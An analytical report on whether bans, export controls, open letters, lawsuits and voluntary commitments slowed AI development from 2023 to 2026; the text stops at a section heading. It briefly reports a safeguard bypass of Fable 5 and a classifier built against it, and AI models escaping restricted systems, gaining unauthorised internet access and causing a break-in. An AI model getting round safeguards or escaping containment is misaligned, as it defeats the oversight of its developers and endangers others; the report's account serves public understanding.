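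The Garante's *ChatGPT* notice of 12 April gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet a list of conditions. The company had to explain how it used personal data, ask Italian users to confirm that they were adults, and let people correct or delete false statements about themselves. It also had to let people who had never used ChatGPT object to the use of their data. OpenAI could keep training on users' data, but its legal ground had to be consent or "legitimate interest" rather than its contract with them.

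OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) lists new information about training data, an age check at sign-up, and a form that let users across the European Union object to training on their data. Some of the new information was also available to people outside Europe, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023). These changes closely match the Garante's list and came within weeks of it, so the order probably caused them, or at least brought them forward.

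The regulator had less success with a fine. It fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to PPC Land.

### Did Italian programmers get less done?

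Italian developers' output fell by about 50% on the Monday and Tuesday after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered, according to the summary of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). The study covered over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It compared those two days with the same days a week earlier, then compared the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries.

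The 50% is the drop in the chance that a user published a release (a finished version of a program that others can install) on a given day, which is a much narrower measure than output. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4%. This sample contains only about 440 cases of a user publishing a release on a given day across all three countries. The margin of error runs from a fall of about a tenth to about nine-tenths.

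Broader measures, such as total activity and code uploaded, did not change significantly for these users, and no measure changed significantly for users who listed no organisation. The main results cover four measures for two groups over two periods, making sixteen tests. Only one, for releases in the first two days, showed a significant effect of the ban. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in sixteen tests.

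A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced the first paper with a larger study.

| | April 2023 version | June 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain |
| Main comparison | Two working days before and after | Four working days before and after |
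| Main measure | Publishing a release | Any of several kinds of coding activity, and the share of proposed changes that projects accepted |
| Main result | Releases half as likely among users with an organisation | No overall change in output; gains for less experienced users |

In the new version, the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' work, though users became less likely to close issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes). Experienced users, those with accounts from before 2017, closed fewer issues but otherwise worked much as before. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and projects accepted a larger share of their changes. The gain in quality remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

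Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not recognise. They also say that ChatGPT may simply have distracted the beginners. They had no data on who used it.

A third estimate points the other way. *Beyond Code* (2025) finds that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban.

All three estimates use the same sudden ban, which fixes the date of the change, so their disagreement must come largely from which users, days and kinds of work the researchers chose to count. The ban was also short and began just before Easter, which leaves few days to study. The first version is dated 20 April, while ChatGPT was still blocked, and its data stop on 11 April. Its 50% estimate of the ban's effect is the least reliable of the three.

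The ban was also easy to get round. In both versions, Google searches for virtual private networks and the use of Tor, software that hides a user's location, rose in Italy after the ban. Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot also remained available. The studies therefore measure the effect of making one product harder to reach, which is probably smaller than the effect of losing access to all AI tools.

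### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, two months after deciding that a similar model was too dangerous for the public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company now trusted its safeguards more. If a user asked about a high-risk area of biology or cybersecurity, the weaker Opus 4.8 would usually answer instead of Fable 5. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners.

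| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreigner can use either model, and Anthropic shuts both off for everyone |
| 26 June | A second letter lets approved US organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

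The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the department has not published the letter, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for it. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

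Both grounds were legally doubtful. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over remote access. Mayer Brown adds that a rule about particular countries had never been the basis for requiring a licence for every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

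### What was the order for?

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, the Commerce Department's export office, said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said the decision had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

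Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that there was little to evaluate. It says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, several found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

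If those tests are right, the order barely limited attackers, because several other models would have given them the same help. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has published no analysis to compare it with. Officials may have worried less about this technique than about what a better one might unlock in a model as strong as Mythos 5.

The suspicion that the order was political rests on earlier disputes between Anthropic and the government. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also reportedly refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The order came in a secret letter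 to one company, without published criteria, which did little to dispel the suspicion. But the government also restricted OpenAI's next release that month, and it lifted the order on Anthropic in under three weeks once the company changed its safeguards. The evidence for a political motive is circumstantial, and the official explanation is hard to check.

### Did anyone get less done without Fable 5?

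Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the shutdown to test whether a better model helps programmers in practice. Fable 5 had solved 80% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, while Opus 4.8, the best Anthropic model still available, had solved 69%. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

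The measure was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that developers merged within seven days. The share of the first group's pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82% before the shutdown to under 1% during it, when most named Opus 4.8. The merge rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The developers also opened slightly more pull requests per day during the shutdown than before Fable 5's release.

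This is good evidence that losing Fable 5 did not disrupt routine coding, but weaker evidence that the model was no better than the alternatives. Developers had already merged about 93% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves, so a merge shows only that the developer was satisfied. The merge rate also differed by 2.6 percentage points between two periods when nobody had Fable 5, which is more than the effect Hua was trying to detect.

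Only 27% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5 in the two weeks after it returned. Hua had picked these developers because they tried the model in its first three days, so some decline was likely anyway. Anthropic had also limited subscribers' use of the model, and its new safeguards blocked harmless coding requests more often. Still, many of the developers evidently managed well enough with something else.

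### Did development pause?

Neither government told a company to stop building models. Italy's order affected one country's users. The American order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models, even if they worked in the United States, until the second letter exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later. Some of Anthropic's staff also spent those weeks examining the Amazon report and building the new safeguards.

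Anthropic's release dates show no clear interruption. It released Sonnet 5 on 30 June, the day the controls ended, and Opus 5 on 24 July. Opus 5 came 57 days after Opus 4.8, about two weeks longer than the 42 days between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but Opus 5.5 then took 60 days with no ban in place. Chinese competitors were not waiting either, as Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July.

Release dates are a crude guide because companies finish training a model well before they release it. A two-week disruption in June could have delayed a later model by a few days without anyone outside the company noticing. A longer ban might have mattered more, because Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8, and a company has less money to develop its next model if it can't sell its most expensive one.

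### What remained after the models came back

The clearest change was to Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, so the classifier's extra false alarms may have made the model harder to use without making anyone much safer.

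Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The draft scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. An agreed scale would help, because in June the government and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions from the same report. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, though Anthropic helped write that criterion.

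Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful future models, staff to help test them and quick warnings about serious bypasses. It describes these promises as a mixture of new proposals and work already under way, and the executive order of 2 June had already invited companies to share models before release. The shutdown added the threat of restrictions. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the voluntary process. In his letter of 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also reserved the right to change the terms again.

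OpenAI also limited access to new models, without receiving a letter of its own. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It called this a short-term step while officials worked out the process under the executive order. According to Axios, OpenAI had described the government's reviews of its model as unsustainable. The order against Anthropic two weeks earlier must have made refusing look riskier, but OpenAI might have agreed anyway because of the executive order. By July the public could compare a GPT-5.6 model with Kimi K3 on the Arena site, so the restriction probably lasted only a few weeks.

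Foreign governments had more reason to make lasting changes. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. They compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, and Russia and China built or revived theirs, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

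Frontier AI is harder to duplicate than a set of satellites. The cost of training a leading model has been multiplying by 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for such models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think most countries can realistically aim to run models on their own soil, but cannot train them at the leaders' pace. For now, the models they could run are mostly open-weight ones, many of them Chinese, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future ones.

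## Did public calls for a pause slow anything?

A government can cut off a model within hours, but an open letter can only work by persuading the executives who decide what to train or the officials who could stop them. The best-known letter calling for a pause appeared in March 2023. By September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown themselves.

### The six-month letter

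In a letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The request was narrow, since it did not cover other AI research or products already on the market (Future of Life Institute, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, 2023), and only a few companies could train such a system at the time.

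More than 1,100 people had signed by the end of the month, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, according to Fortune (2023). Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, signed as head of the AI company Conjecture. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reports that Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed too. Within two months the letter had over 50,000 signatures. The heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose companies would have had to pause, did not sign.

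For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), wrote to 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They received 37 replies and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and several did not think it was the right request. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Most did not share the fears of catastrophe in the letter and worried more about misinformation, fraud and lost jobs.

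The signatories signed mainly to draw attention to their concerns, some to push regulators to act and others to let the public know that experts were worried. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies cover for being cautious, because a firm that slows down alone risks losing to its competitors. These answers come from the quarter of signatories who replied. They replied weeks after the letter, when it was already clear that no company had stopped, so some may have remembered their hopes as lower than they were.

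### Did anyone stop training?

No developer announced a pause. That June, Musk said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" and had wanted to put his view on record (Mollman 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). A month later he launched his own AI company, xAI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in a September interview that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" (Albergotti 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*).

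The letter's terms allowed most of the models released over those six months, so counting releases is a poor test of its effect. Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 both came out in July 2023, for example, and neither was more powerful than GPT-4. A better test is whether anyone was training a model stronger than GPT-4. OpenAI apparently was not, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. But he said this about two weeks after the letter became public, which is too soon for the letter to have changed such a large plan.

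Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May that the company was training Gemini, and when Google announced the largest version in December, it reported better results than GPT-4's on most benchmarks. Complying with the letter would therefore have delayed Google, while OpenAI would have given up very little. Google could have made up some of the lost time afterwards, since the letter left it free to keep buying chips. Investment in AI companies also continued, and in September Amazon agreed to put up to $4 billion into Anthropic.

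Pichai described a collective action problem, in which no company gains by stopping alone. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google that spring to warn about AI, thought a pause made no sense because the research would happen in China instead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei later wrote that slowing down had not made much sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

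Reiner told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought companies had slowed down, but that it was impossible to know. Companies might have shelved projects without telling anyone. The public record of training, releases and investment shows no sign of a slowdown.

### Hearings, polls and the effect of ChatGPT

Tegmark says his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He credits the letter with prompting hearings in the US Senate and making politicians comfortable asking questions about AI. He also cites a poll from that September in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November.

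All of this came after the letter, but it also came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and of GPT-4 eight days before the date on the letter. Those products had already brought AI wide press coverage and millions of users. Italy's privacy order against ChatGPT came just after the letter appeared, so at least one regulator was acting for its own reasons. Altman was the main witness at the Senate's first big hearing in May, and senators would probably have wanted to question the maker of ChatGPT even without the letter.

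The letter more plausibly changed what people said about AI than whether they discussed it. Many people privately had doubts about the pace of development, and a long list of well-known names showed them that others did too. Vardi called it the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the market. But the poll can't show that the letter changed anyone's mind unless pollsters had asked the same question before March. Public support for a pause also didn't lead to one. In the same interview, Tegmark complained that the United States had no AI regulation at all.

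### Did the warnings work as advertising?

Some critics think such warnings help the companies they are supposed to restrain. If experts say a product might soon outsmart humanity, investors may conclude that it is very valuable. The 2023 letter described laboratories racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds", language that could serve as a sales pitch.

Investors were already rushing into AI, though. Weeks before the letter, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, launched a search engine built on OpenAI's technology and announced that "a race starts today." Most of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were academics with no AI product to sell. Meta, whose leaders were much less worried about catastrophe, also spent heavily on AI in the following years.

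Critics have a better case against the warnings of 2026, because the people giving them run AI companies. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, in the largest share sale on record. Eleven days later Amodei published an essay announcing that Anthropic had delayed training its next model for safety reasons, and the shares rose about 7% that morning. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy it. So the rise can't be credited to the essay, though investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious cost.

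Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in its prospectus in October, warning that it could cost revenue and let competitors get ahead. OpenAI put off its own share sale for the year while it worked on safety, according to Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Neither decision looks much like marketing, though companies can believe their warnings and still benefit from them.

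David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls the rules that Amodei wants "regulatory capture", because only large companies can afford to comply with them. If he is right, Amodei's warnings could change who builds AI without slowing the leaders.

### From pausing to pacing

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, who had dismissed the 2023 call for a pause, signed this statement. The companies kept working towards superintelligence. In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become, which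 assumes that someone will build one.

The mood inside the companies changed in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Amodei signed it too. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

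A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve safety. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him that day, and that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

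*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an agreement.

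### Who slowed down in 2026, and why?

Companies interrupted some of their work in the second half of 2026, but it is unclear how much of this was because of the public calls for a pause.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI stopped one type of training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face break-in, and early signs that its Astra model could reach a critical level of hacking ability |
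| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of its safety standards |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment (making a model behave as intended) |

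The September appeals cannot explain the first interruption, because Heath (2026) reported it on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Altman had already said in late July that developers might need to slow down. OpenAI used the two-week interruption partly to tighten security in its research systems and add monitoring, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

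The suspension in September followed another escape and ended after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted systems, and fixed the flaws they found. One was a bug in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software depends on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The escape alone would have been a good reason to stop, so the company might well have paused without any essay or resignation.

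Public pressure probably counted for more in the decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns, and that OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Commercial reasons may also have played a part. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman was considering a coordinated slowdown that month, while OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

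Anthropic's delay is the one most likely to have been caused by the appeals, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. But he was also making the appeal himself, so the essay and the delay probably both came from the same change of mind. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

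UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for part of the delay. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start. It also notes that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 in November. The newsletter still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. If the delay holds, it will affect models that the public sees in 2027, and rivals that did not wait could gain the same six weeks on Anthropic.

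The appeals had a clearer effect on outside access to AI companies. Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same step within hours. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that, according to Amodei, recommends similar steps across the industry. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

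### Asking a court to stop it

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit organisations, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on a California law against unfair business practices and say they have had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with harms from AI. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that they cite Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance that AI development leads to disastrous outcomes.

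The suit has so far changed nothing for users of the companies' products, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. An earlier attempt came in June 2023, when plaintiffs in a proposed class action asked a federal court to freeze the development of OpenAI's products and commercial access to them until the company had set up safeguards and an independent council, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. No freeze followed.

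Two state cases may matter more. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it had already paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. It resumed on 1 October, and Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October to stop it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the systems share human values.

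A court order would bind the companies it names, which no letter has done, but Chinese developers and American companies outside the lawsuit could keep going. Unless other governments imposed limits too, a long freeze would hold back the most advanced AI for several months and then mostly change who builds it.

### Local bans on data centres

Local governments can stop construction of the data centres that AI depends on. In August 2025 the city council of St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year, and other American towns and counties have passed similar temporary bans. Residents usually object to the noise and the use of electricity and water rather than to AI itself.

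A ban like this stops construction inside the town, but it has a smaller effect on AI because the company can apply somewhere else. Suppose a county refuses a 300-megawatt data centre, and the company opens an identical one in the next state eight months later than planned. A tally of blocked projects would count 300 megawatts as lost, but the company has lost only eight months' use of them. If it had expected some refusals and applied in several places at once, it might have lost nothing. Local bans would slow AI much more if so many places passed them that companies ran out of sites with enough electricity.

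## Did voluntary commitments change what AI companies do?

People have used open letters and lawsuits to try to stop AI companies, but governments have more often asked the companies to promise to proceed carefully, and the companies have readily signed. These promises matter only if a company then does something it would otherwise have skipped. That is hard to establish because companies choose which promises to sign and no regulator checks whether they keep them.

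### What the companies promised

| Promise | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | Sixteen companies, in three rounds | Eight subjects, including testing, security and public reporting |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, not all the same ones | A published safety framework by February 2025 |
| Framework under the executive order of June 2026 | Any developer that wants to take part | Early government access to models with strong hacking ability |
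| White House accord, September 2026 | Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration. They said they would attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about dangers, protect unreleased weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also said they would label AI-generated audio and images, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

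According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, which exempted GPT-4 and Claude 2. The law firm found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement but noted that the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. Eight more companies signed the commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

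The Seoul commitments went further. Each company promised to publish a framework setting its own thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a different kind of cooperation. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government up to 30 days' early access and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The order has no criteria for choosing them, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out. In August an official said the administration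 had finalised the arrangement, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Participation is voluntary, but the Fable 5 cut-off showed that the Commerce Department has other ways to restrict a model.

### Scoring sixteen companies on their own documents

Researchers have checked the 2023 White House commitments more thoroughly than any other voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an extract from the original text. They gave each of sixteen companies one point for an indicator if the company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised, and zero if not. They left out leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

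Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed 76% of the time. About half of the scores were ones, so random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, and 76% is only about midway between that and perfect agreement. The whole team settled the rest by discussion and blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83%, Google 80%, Meta and Amazon 67%, and Apple 13%. The paper's group averages are slightly lower than its individual scores imply, possibly because a few scores changed between drafts, but the differences are too small to affect the findings.

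| What the company promised | Companies that showed it publicly, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Set up or join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 7 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Red-team for every listed kind of risk | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

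Companies got full marks where the promise was easy to keep. Every developer wants to advertise what its models can do, and all sixteen got the point for a forum by joining the same government-run consortium. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but most companies received those points automatically because they made no models that generate either. The seven that did averaged 84%.

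Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the top three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, each met two of the three indicators.

### What a public document can prove

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. The difference matters especially for security, where a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Apple, which is famously secretive, scored zero on protecting model weights, but it would be surprising if it had no protection against theft by its own staff.

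A point can also overstate what a company does. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform stops it from detecting some abuse. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found similar problems in 2024 by looking at what the companies' programmes covered. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws, but not ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the White House text names. Meta replied that it tested for the ability to hack autonomously, which could be a first step towards self-copying.

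OpenAI got a point for red-teaming against all the listed risks. But a whistleblower had told the *Washington Post* that the company compressed internal testing of GPT-4o into a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A company can test for every listed risk and still test badly. Public documents rarely show how long the testers had, or whether anyone could have stopped the release.

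The first seven companies to sign scored an average of 69%, compared with 42.5% for the eight that followed two months later. Wang and colleagues think this is because the commitments fitted the first group's business better, not because signing early made companies behave better. The six highest scorers were all in the first group and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. The seventh company, Inflection, signed on the same day but scored 37%, the same as Palantir and Scale AI, which signed later. Inflection is an imperfect test, though, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024.

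Measuring the effect of signing would also require scores for the same companies before July 2023 and for similar companies that never signed. Those scores would allow a difference-in-differences study, but almost every leading American developer signed, so the comparison group would be mostly foreign or new companies.

The voluntary commitments may have led to the founding of the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in July 2023, the same month they promised to create or join a body for sharing information about risks. They might have formed it anyway, since companies facing regulation often form industry groups, but the promise probably influenced when they did so and what the forum focused on.

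### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The Seoul commitments are easier to assess because they required companies to publish a framework by a deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one when the Seoul summit opened in May 2024, so the promise added little for the three developers whose models worried people most. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. At least nine of the sixteen signatories had a framework by then. xAI had only a draft, which it replaced with a finished version in August, and Mistral had published none.

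Companies that publish a framework in the same fortnight as a deadline are probably responding to it. This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary commitment changed anything, but it only shows an effect on whether and when companies published. European rules that took effect that August would have pushed several of them to write a framework anyway, so the commitment may have made those companies publish only half a year sooner. A framework also binds a company only as tightly as the company wants, since the company writes the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and can revise the text.

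### Promises with a way out

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. It also dropped persuasion from the dangers it tests for under the framework.

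There is a reasonable case for the clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model without them. If a dangerous model is already available, keeping strict safeguards on a similar one protects few people and loses customers. But if three developers all have such a clause and one releases a model without safeguards, the second can relax its rules, and the third can then point to both. The least careful developer would influence everyone's standard, which a shared commitment should prevent.

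Anthropic's framework once committed it to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. The third version abandons that commitment, according to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei responded with a list of decisions that had required sacrifices from the company, including support for California's AI safety law, heavy filtering of biology requests, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were large, but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.

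Safety frameworks did not require most of the decisions on Amodei's list. Anthropic also delayed its next training run by at least six weeks in November 2026, after dropping its promise to slow down unilaterally. The text of a framework is therefore a poor guide to what a company will do, because a company can weaken a promise and still act cautiously, or keep a strong promise that has not yet been tested.

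Other changes are harder to classify as strengthening or weakening a commitment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records new thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a new threshold reflects a better understanding of the danger or moves the limit just as models approach it.

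### A threshold that OpenAI crossed

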